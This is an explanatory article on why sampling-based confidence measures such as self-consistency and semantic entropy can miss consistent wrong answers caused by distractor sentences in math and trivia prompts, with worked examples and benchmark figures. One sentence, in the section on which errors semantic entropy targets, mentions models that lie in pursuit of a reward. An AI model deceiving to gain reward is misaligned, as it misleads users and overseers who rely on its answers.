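# Why self-consistency and semantic entropy miss systematic errors caused by distractor context

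## What do self-consistency and semantic entropy measure?

Large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so developers need another way to judge how far to trust an answer. One widely used approach is to send the model the same prompt several times and measure how often the same answer comes back. Self-consistency, from researchers at Google in 2022, and semantic entropy, from a group at Oxford in 2023, both work this way and do well on many benchmarks. But because the prompt is the same each time, a misleading sentence in it can push all the responses towards the same wrong answer.

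Sampling a model repeatedly is informative only because its output varies. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces more or less the same text on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a number called the random seed determines the draws. The temperature setting controls how widely the draws spread. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. All the variation between samples therefore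 comes from the probabilities that this one prompt produces.

### Self-consistency

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) built on chain-of-thought prompting, which uses a few worked examples to get the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They sampled 40 solutions to each question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, then discarded the reasoning and chose the most common final answer. Given answers a₁ to aₘ, the method picks the a that maximizes Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if aᵢ matches a and 0 otherwise.

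One example in the self-consistency paper asks how far a cyclist rode between two stops on a 60-mile trip, if he first stopped after 20 miles and stopped again 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25 by different routes, one as 60 − 20 − 15 and the other as 45 − 20. The example illustrates the hypothesis behind the method, that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while mistakes tend to produce different ones. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, voting over sampled answers raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

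Wang and colleagues also noticed that *sampling agreement*, the share of samples that give the winning answer, correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and they proposed it as an estimate of uncertainty. They wrote that low consistency can indicate that the model has low confidence. Many later error detectors go further and treat high agreement as a sign that the answer is right, as Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Too Consistent to Detect*. This fails when the model makes what they call a *self-consistent error*, a wrong answer that it gives under greedy decoding and then repeats, in meaning, in every random sample. They test for these errors using 15 samples at temperature 0.5.

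The 2022 paper contains one small experiment on flawed prompts. Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the reasoning of their worked examples with random ones, leaving only the final answers intact. Greedy accuracy for LaMDA-137B, another Google model, fell from 17.1% to 14.9%. Voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on the damaged prompt to 23.4%, compared with 27.7% for voting on the clean prompt. Voting therefore more than made up for the drop in greedy accuracy, but the damaged prompt still lowered voting accuracy by about four points. This is a fairly gentle test, however, because the damaged examples didn't give the model an answer to the actual question.

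### Semantic entropy

Voting needs answers that software can compare directly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Free text is harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) refined the method, which has three steps.

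The first step is to draw samples. The *Nature* experiments used ten per question at temperature 1, plus one answer at temperature 0.1, which the researchers treated as the model's best attempt and graded for correctness. The earlier paper had found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best, balancing the samples' accuracy against their diversity.

Semantic entropy then groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" A second language model judges whether the answers entail each other. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model that classifies pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. When they labelled 300 generations by hand, they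 found it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. The *Nature* team chose GPT-3.5.

The last step computes the entropy over the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of a group. When the model's token probabilities are available, p comes from adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in the group. When they are not, a "discrete" version uses the share of samples in the group instead, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

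Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and ten invented answers:

| Group | Answers in it | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "It's Sydney" (1) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Without grouping, the six distinct strings would give an entropy of 1.70, nearly half of it due to phrasing. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 (about 2.30). Self-consistency applied to the same answers returns Canberra with an agreement of 0.6.

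Agreement depends only on the size of the largest group, while entropy also depends on how the remaining samples divide. If the four samples outside the largest group had all been Sydney, agreement would still be 0.6 but entropy would drop to 0.67. When all ten samples have the same meaning, agreement is 1 and entropy is 0, whether the shared answer is Canberra or Sydney.

Ten samples can also miss less likely answers. An answer that the model would give 5% of the time is missing from about 60% of ten-sample batches (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that discrete semantic entropy computed from ten samples is, on average, lower than the entropy obtained from a hundred. The grouping step can also separate answers that belong together or merge answers that differ. In the *Nature* paper, the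 method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so measured uncertainty where there was hardly any. The Oxford group's blog post, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describes a case where the method merged "brain" with "central nervous system" on a question about encephalitis that depended on the distinction.

### Other signals of confidence

*Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the words it generates. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average the log probabilities instead. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that token probability is the only confidence signal that exists by construction, whereas researchers have to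 elicit or interpret the others. For one-word answers at temperature 1, it comes close to sampling agreement, since the share of samples with a given answer converges on that answer's probability. The two measures differ when an answer has many wordings, which split its probability between them. They also differ when the model reasons first, because the probability of the final answer then depends on one particular chain of reasoning and may be close to 1 only because that reasoning has already reached the answer.

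*Verbalized confidence* is a level of confidence that the model states in words or numbers. An early paper, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), used prompts full of arithmetic questions with answers and lines such as "Confidence: 19%", which the model then had to continue. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of asking for confidence. The model gave its answer and a probability together, gave the probability in a second turn, or chose from phrases such as "Almost certain", which the researchers converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. Asking for several candidate answers before the probabilities generally improved the match between stated confidence and accuracy.

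*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced *P(True)*. The researchers put the model's own answer back into a prompt, asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False, and measured the probability the model gave to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were typically near 50% and poorly calibrated, but they improved when examples were added. Results on short questions also improved when the model was shown several of its other sampled answers for comparison, and the *Nature* paper used a version of this method as a baseline. This form of P(True) is not independent of sampling agreement, because if every sampled answer is Sydney, the model sees no different answer to compare it with.

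Another method, the *hidden-state probe*, is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, rather than its output, to predict whether the answer is correct. Unlike the other methods, it needs a training set of answers already marked right or wrong.

### Calibration and ranking

There are two standard ways to grade a confidence score, and they can give opposite verdicts. Calibration asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), for which one sorts n answers into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

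ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here acc is the share of correct answers in a bin and conf is the bin's average confidence. Zero is perfect.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins. It depends only on the order of the scores, and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

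If seven of ten answers are right, a score that assigns 0.7 to every answer has an ECE of zero because confidence equals accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. A score that gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one has an AUROC of 1. With ten equal-width bins, however, all ten answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.978 and accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is 0.278.

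Published results show milder versions of both cases. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found nearly equal ECEs for verbalized confidence (0.036), agreement between samples (0.043) and a signal from the model's internals (0.037). Yet agreement had more than double the "resolution" of verbalized confidence, meaning that accuracy differed much more between its high-confidence and low-confidence answers. This comparison is rough because the pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal. The opposite pattern appeared when Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier on trivia to predict which questions a model could answer and then applied it to arithmetic. The classifier had a strong AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, and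 it also penalizes bad calibration. A constant 50% would score 0.25, and the same classifier with broader training scored 0.042.

AUROC is usually a fairer test of sampling methods than calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement changes in coarse steps set by the number of samples. Calibration still matters to a user who acts on a reported confidence of 90%. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ECE on trivia questions was 0.068 when the model stated a probability with its answer and 0.140 when the researchers estimated it from ten samples.

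Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a probe. An average like this can hide a group of errors that the measure misses altogether. Suppose four in five wrong answers get lower confidence than every right answer, while the fifth ties with the right ones. The AUROC is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, even though the measure can't separate a fifth of the wrong answers from the right ones.

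### Distractors

A *distractor* is text in the prompt that does not help answer the question and may make a wrong answer more likely, whether or not the text itself states an answer.

*Irrelevant context* is a distractor that leaves the correct answer unchanged and doesn't assert a different one. An example is the problem "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells 15. Her cousin's shop has 8 shelves. How many rolls does she have left?" The shelves don't affect the answer, which is still 9. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GSM-IC, a benchmark of such problems. *Misleading context* states or supports a wrong answer, such as the passage "Sydney, the capital of Australia, lies on the east coast" placed before a question about Australia's capital.

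Text that looks irrelevant may be useful, in which case it is not a distractor in this sense. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and the model's top continuations included "love" and "football". Adding a sentence about Russians speaking Russian before it shifted the top continuations towards "Spanish". However, context that was from an unrelated topic or made of random tokens slightly lowered the correct answer's score in most of the models tested.

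### Which errors semantic entropy targets

In their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". By "arbitrary" they mean that the answer is "sensitive to irrelevant details such as random seed". In their example, a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the model sometimes names the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, even though the instructions are identical.

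In the same passage they exclude errors with similar symptoms but different causes: models that are consistently wrong because their training data contained common misconceptions, models that "lie" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. They write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's press release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The paper's discussion section repeats this limitation for models that are confidently wrong and adds that such cases need separate treatment.

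Later measurements support this for misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for hidden-state probes. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average (0.115, against 0.060 for right answers), but the two groups overlapped too much for the difference to be useful in practice.

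None of the excluded categories mentions distractors. The closest are systematic failures of reasoning or generalization and, in OATML's own list of what the method will miss, training that does not carry over to "a new setting or context". The paper's results don't establish whether the method misses errors caused by distractors, because the researchers withheld the reference passages that come with some of their datasets. With the passages, the models made too few mistakes to study. Earlier experiments by Kuhn and colleagues did include a dataset with passages, CoQA, on which semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.77, but those passages were there to help the model answer.

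Semantic entropy can miss a repeated wrong answer, so low entropy does not in general show that an answer is correct. This does not refute the *Nature* paper, which never claimed otherwise. The paper's definition of a confabulation does seem to cover errors caused by distractors, though. A stray sentence about shelves is surely an "irrelevant detail", and an answer that changes when someone adds it is arbitrary in the ordinary sense. But the method varies only the random seed and keeps the prompt fixed, so it can detect sensitivity to the seed but not to the added sentence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending the method by also varying the input, either by rephrasing the question or by posing counterfactual scenarios.

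## Why can a distractor leave the sampled answers in agreement?

All of a model's samples for a prompt come from the same distribution, P(answer | question, context), where the context includes any distractor. A distractor can change this distribution. Drawing more samples then gives a better estimate of the changed distribution, but it can't reveal the change, because none of the samples come from the prompt without the distractor.

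### What more samples establish

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the most probable answer eventually wins the vote as the number of samples grows, because each answer's share of the samples approaches its probability. Voting accuracy on any one question therefore tends to 1 if the most probable answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. If the right answer is possible but not the most probable, more sampling makes it more likely to appear at least once but less likely to win the vote.

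Semantic entropy behaves the same way. Farquhar and colleagues define it as conditional on the input, and they note that the estimate based on counting samples converges by the law of large numbers. If the input contains a distractor, this estimate converges on the entropy of the model's answer distribution with that distractor present.

In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that keeps sampling until it can certify, at a chosen error rate, that a given answer is the model's most probable one. They call this "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". If a distractor has made a wrong answer the most probable, the algorithm can certify it as the most probable without making any statistical error.

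The samples behave like independent draws from a distribution that depends on the prompt, so the problem is not that they influence one another. Bay and Yearick analysed five runs in which a small Llama model produced 256 samples for each of 500 competition math problems. For a given problem, the share of correct answers varied between runs by barely more than chance would produce (a correlation of about 0.0007).

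An older version of this argument concerns juries. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if each juror is right more than half the time, and the jurors vote independently given the truth, the majority in a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors hear the same evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it may fool all of them. The votes are then independent only given the evidence. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, so even a very large, unanimous jury can be wrong.

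Dietrich and List call evidence misleading if it would lead even an ideal observer to the wrong verdict. A passage that asserts a false answer is misleading in this sense if the reader has no other way to check the answer. A careful reader would ignore a stray sentence in a math problem, so the assumption that fails there is a different one in their model, that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence correctly. Adding jurors doesn't help in either case.

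### A worked example

In one problem from Shi and colleagues, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's current age. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The added distractor is that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age.

Suppose a model sometimes gives one of three wrong answers. It gets 26 by adding six to 20 and forgetting the two years, 12 by subtracting six from 18, and 4 by working out Jessica's age twenty years ago. The table shows invented probabilities for each answer under the clean prompt and under two possible effects of the distractor. In a *concentrated shift*, most of the probability moves to one wrong answer. In a *scattered shift*, it spreads over several wrong answers.

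| Case | Probability of 24 | Wrong answers | Entropy (nats) | 24 wins a ten-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.90 | 26 (0.05), 12 (0.05) | 0.39 | over 99% |
| Concentrated shift | 0.05 | 4 (0.90), 26 (0.05) | 0.39 | under 1% |
| Scattered shift | 0.40 | 26, 12 and 4 (0.20 each) | 1.33 | about 62% |

The clean prompt and the concentrated shift have the same entropy because entropy depends only on the probabilities, which are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 in both cases, and not on which answer has which probability. The largest group also has a probability of 0.90 in both, so no threshold on entropy or sampling agreement can accept the clean answer and reject the distracted one.

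Drawing more samples doesn't help tell these two cases apart. Ten samples all agree about 35% of the time in both (0.9¹⁰). If one prompt in five has undergone the concentrated shift and the rest are clean, a unanimous answer is wrong about 20% of the time, whether the model draws ten samples or fifty. Changing the temperature doesn't help much either. For a one-token answer, it makes the probabilities more even or less even but never changes their order, so 4 stays ahead of 24. When the model reasons first, the order can change, but not necessarily in favour of the right answer.

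In the scattered case, both methods work fairly well. The right answer, 24, is still the most common one even though it has less than half the probability. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that even an answer with 20% of the samples can win if all the wrong answers differ, and that the worst case is when all the wrong answers are identical. With ties broken at random, 24 wins about 62% of ten-sample votes and about 90% of forty-sample votes. The entropy of 1.33 is also high enough to be a clear sign of a possible error. However, a system that withholds high-entropy answers will also withhold 24 when it wins the vote.

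Voting also settles faster on the concentrated error than on the scattered right answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound that covers self-consistency. With K samples, A possible answers and a gap of γ between the two highest probabilities, the most probable answer wins with probability at least

1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2)

In the concentrated case the gap is 0.85, and ten samples guarantee that 4 wins about 95% of the time. In the scattered case the gap is 0.20, and the same guarantee for 24 takes 200 samples. A system that stops sampling once the winner looks clear would therefore tend to stop sooner in the concentrated case, where it can't detect the error.

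A better way of choosing among the samples may not produce the right answer, because most ten-sample batches in the concentrated case don't contain 24. The right answer can also be missing from the samples on ordinary questions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions and found that, when the majority vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples only 43% of the time.

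### Do wrong answers concentrate or scatter?

The example shows that a concentrated shift would defeat both methods, but not that distractors cause such shifts. The case against resampling needs evidence that they do. That claim also conflicts with self-consistency's assumption that errors spread across different answers, which *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) repeats.

That assumption often holds on ordinary problems. In the Llama data that Bay and Yearick analysed, voting chose the right answer on 45% of problems, but more than half of the samples were right on only 20%. So in more than half of the cases where voting succeeded, the right answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were split.

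Other results show wrong answers bunching together. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a "collision index", the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. With many samples, the index would be about 0.33 for the scattered shift above and 0.90 for the concentrated one. It therefore measures agreement among the wrong answers specifically, which entropy does not, but computing it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

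Althoubi ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model on five benchmarks, with reasoning mode on and off. The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487 on a set of competition math problems. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern held in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to problems both modes got wrong. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 0.369 to 0.136 on average. For these models, then, reasoning left fewer errors, but the remaining ones were harder to catch by resampling.

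The format of the answer also matters. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the errors agree, and a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers for errors to spread across. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions compared with taking a single sample, although average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. On the worst question, accuracy fell by 47 points, so the right answer had at least 47% of the samples and still lost to one wrong answer. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

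None of these experiments added distractors. The closest is a test by Ding (2026), cited by Althoubi, where shuffling the order of multiple-choice options cut majority-vote accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29. Some of the original agreement evidently came from an option's position in the list, an irrelevant feature of the prompt that all the samples shared.

Whether a distractor makes the sampled answers agree or scatter probably depends on how many ways it gives the model to go wrong. A passage that gives Jessica's age as 31 supplies an answer the model can copy in every sample, which favours agreement. So does a stray number that fits into only one obvious calculation. In the earlier problem about the baker, subtracting the 8 shelves as if they were rolls always gives 1. Shi and colleagues report that using the number from the irrelevant sentence is a common error. The sentence about Claire's father,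 however, introduces another person, another date and a multiplication by three, so a model confused by it could make several different errors, which favours scatter.

Published examples of distracted answers may not show whether repeated samples from one prompt would agree. In one from Shi and colleagues, a woman uses an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. After they added a sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every ten months, three ways of prompting the model produced $96, $960 and $192. Each answer is a single greedy output from a different prompt, so any one of those prompts might still give its own wrong answer in every sample.

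A drop in accuracy also doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. With chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's Codex solved 63.1% of problems when the distractor was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was not. Either kind of shift could produce that gap, and telling them apart requires repeated samples from the same distracted prompt.

### Is measuring uncertainty just clustering?

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that the mainstream uncertainty measures for language models all work like clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups by similarity. A clustering algorithm can measure how tight its groups are and how far apart they lie, but not whether they match anything in the world. The paper therefore holds that these uncertainty measures capture how consistent a model is,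 not whether it is right.

In the worked example, this holds fully for semantic entropy and also for a family of methods that score the similarity of every pair of answers and use the scores to estimate the number of distinct meanings. With twenty samples in the example's proportions and perfect similarity scores, the estimate is three meanings for both the clean prompt and the concentrated shift. It is only four for the scattered shift, because this measure counts the groups and ignores their sizes. Real versions use graded similarity scores, so they would not be quite so crude.

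The argument is weaker for P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. Chen and colleagues concede that the mechanism is different here, and argue that the model's internal states form regions of high and low confidence and that P(True) checks which region an answer falls in. Their evidence is a plot in which the states for high scores are separate from those for low scores. But a classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong could also divide the states into two regions, and Chen and colleagues approve of such classifiers. The label-swapping argument doesn't apply to P(True) either, since asking whether 4 is correct is a different question from asking whether 24 is. The model might give 4 a lower score, although the distractor would still be in its context.

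The paper exempts measures based on token-level entropy, disagreement between separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels. But token-level entropy can fail too, because it ignores which answer has the high probability. When the answer is a single token, token-level entropy involves no clustering, yet it is 0.39 for both the clean prompt and the concentrated shift, so clustering isn't really the cause of the problem.

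Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that an uncertainty measure should measure the model's belief, even if that belief is false. In the example, 0.39 accurately describes a model that gives the answer 4 nine times out of ten. They reply that such a score is useless as a safeguard, and that researchers already grade these measures on whether they separate right answers from wrong ones. Their reply seems fair for anyone who uses agreement to decide which answers to trust.

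Their claim that current methods are "fundamentally blind to factual reality" is less convincing. High entropy is a useful warning when the sampled answers scatter, and semantic entropy's results in the *Nature* paper show that such cases are common. They respond that easy cases dominate the average AUROC. How much that matters depends on what share of errors are concentrated on one answer, which they don't measure.

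One of their proposed remedies, which would help answer this, is for researchers to report how many errors a method catches when it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of correct answers, instead of AUROC over a whole benchmark. In the worked example, any entropy threshold that flags 0.1% of clean answers also flags only 0.1% of the concentrated errors, however many of the scattered ones it catches.

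## Do distracted models repeat the same wrong answer in math problems?

Math problems should make it easy to check whether distracted samples agree, because software can compare numerical answers directly. Several benchmarks add distractors to math problems, but most report only how far accuracy falls. The oldest also includes results from repeated sampling, which contradict the strong form of the argument, that a distractor moves every sample to the same wrong answer.

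### Resampling with one irrelevant sentence

Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC from 100 problems in the GSM8K training set. They kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve, and 60 of the 100 take just two steps. They made many versions of each problem by adding a single irrelevant sentence, which varied in topic, in whether it mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem, and in whether its number was close in size to the problem's own. They checked by hand that the added sentences didn't change the answers, and ended up with 58,052 problems. They tested on a random 4,000 of these, about 40 versions of each original.

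The main model was OpenAI's Codex, prompted in four ways. Chain-of-thought prompting showed it one worked example. The zero-shot version had no example, only the words "Let's think step by step". Least-to-most prompting had the model split the problem into smaller questions and answer them in turn, and program prompting had it write a short Python program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with each method, using either a single greedy answer or a vote over 20 samples at temperature 0.7.

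| Prompting method | Original, greedy | Original, vote | With distractor, greedy | With distractor, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 96.0 | 72.4 | 88.1 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 99.0 | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Program | 83.0 | 91.0 | 54.4 | 74.6 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 44.0 | 76.0 | 29.0 | 64.3 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, distractors lowered accuracy by 22.6 points under greedy decoding but by only 7.9 points under voting. Voting removed about two thirds of the loss both here and with least-to-most prompting. It helped less with programs, where the loss shrank from 28.6 to 16.4 points, and least with the zero-shot prompt, where it shrank from 15.0 to 11.7. If distractors usually led most of the samples to the same wrong answer, voting would have chosen that answer and could not have reduced the loss in this way.

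Shi and colleagues also counted how often the right answer appeared at least once among the 20 samples. It appeared for 99.7% of problems with either chain-of-thought or least-to-most prompting, and for 96.5% with the zero-shot prompt.

### What the 99.7% figure rules out

With the two better prompts, all 20 samples missed the right answer on at most 0.3% of the problems, or about 12 in 4,000, so all 20 can have given the same wrong answer on at most that many. The true number may be lower, since the wrong answers to a problem could have differed. Voting with chain-of-thought prompting got about 476 problems wrong, so at least 464 of them had the right answer in one or more samples. The strong form of the argument is therefore false for this model and these distractors.

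Unanimity is a strict test, however, because a problem still counts towards the 99.7% if 19 samples give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer. In that case, agreement is 0.95 and entropy is only 0.20, so a detector that relies on high agreement would probably accept the wrong answer.

The same figure also limits how common these near-unanimous errors can have been. If the right answer has probability q, all 20 samples miss it with probability (1 − q)²⁰. In the concentrated shift from the worked example about Jessica's age, q was 0.05, so all 20 samples would miss the right answer about 36% of the time. If more than about 0.8% of the problems had been like that, the right answer should have been missing from more than 0.3% of them (0.003 / 0.36 ≈ 0.008). For q of 0.10 or less, the limit is about 2.5% of problems, and for q of 0.20 or less it is 26%, which is too loose to be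 useful.

With chain-of-thought prompting, 11.9% of votes were wrong, and at most about a fifth of those can have come from problems where a single wrong answer had 90% or more of the probability. With least-to-most prompting, 6.6% of votes were wrong, and the limit is a bit over a third. These limits ignore chance variation. The remaining wrong votes came from weaker majorities, but we don't know how much weaker, because Shi and colleagues published accuracy and recall but not how the samples were divided among the answers.

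Voting looks less effective when a problem counts as solved only if the model gets it right under every added sentence in the test. By that measure, even the best method, least-to-most prompting with voting, solved only 45% of the original problems. For the other 55%, a wrong answer won the vote under at least one added sentence. Without voting, the same method solved 18%, and chain-of-thought prompting with voting solved 30%.

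This measure is demanding because one wrong vote among about 40 versions is enough to fail a problem. If least-to-most prompting's roughly 264 wrong votes had been spread across problems at random, only about 7% of the problems would have had none (0.934⁴⁰). In fact 45% had none, so the wrong votes were clustered, with nearly five for each problem that had any. The 45% figure therefore shows that some problems were much easier to disrupt than others, but not that wrong majorities were common. Shi and colleagues suggest that a better way of using the samples could reduce the damage further, since the right answer is nearly always among them.

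### How one distractor leads to different errors

In the soap problem from the previous section, a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months led to three unrelated mistakes. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model ignored that a bar lasts two months and counted one bar per month, for a total of $96. With least-to-most prompting, it confused the neighbour's ten months with the life of a bar, arrived at $80 for ten months, and then multiplied that by 12 to get $960. The Python program multiplied 12 by two instead of dividing, which gave 24 bars and a cost of $192. Only the $960 answer uses the number from the distractor. In the other two cases, the extra sentence seems to have disrupted the reasoning without adding anything to the calculation.

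The problem about Jessica's age also produced three different answers. Codex got 14 by subtracting six from 20. It got 2 after a long piece of faulty algebra about Claire's father, and 12 by subtracting six from Claire's age instead of adding it.

In another published example, however, the wrong answers agreed. Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and the distractor is that her mother's monthly rent is $10. All three prompting methods subtracted the rent and answered $66 instead of $76. Rent looks like a withdrawal, so there is one obvious way to misuse the number. These answers also come from different prompts rather than repeated samples, but they fit the idea that agreement depends on how many wrong calculations a distractor suggests.

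### Distractors that suggest one calculation

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested distractors much like Lucy's rent. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For a variant called GSM-NoOp, they added statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer.

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Another problem asks how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins, and mentions a plan to donate three loaves and two muffins. The difference is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both removed the donated items first and answered $39. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude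 that models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding them, for instance by treating any mention of a discount as multiplication.

Adding the extra statement to the same templates lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. The researchers also put eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers, in the prompt. This made little difference to several models, although it helped some that were weaker on ordinary problems.

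Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer, 185, which suggests that many samples from one model would probably give it too. But Mirzadeh and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, and they published only accuracy, not the distribution of answers. They used greedy decoding for most models. It wasn't available for the o1 models, whose responses to the same prompt varied between runs, but the researchers didn't report how often the final answer changed.

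The loaves problem also shows that a shared "wrong" answer can come from a shared reading of the question, since someone could reasonably think it asks about the food left after the donation. Resampling wouldn't reveal this kind of error either.

### Increasing the number of distractors

GSM-IC adds a single sentence to each problem. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built GSM-DC, a benchmark that let them set the exact number of distractors. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. A program picks a path through the graph as the solution, then adds quantities that may depend on the path but never affect it, so the answer can't change. It then turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

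One example problem asks how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. The Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The problem also includes distractor sentences about the Engineering Campus's supermarkets and the Arts Campus's seafood shops.

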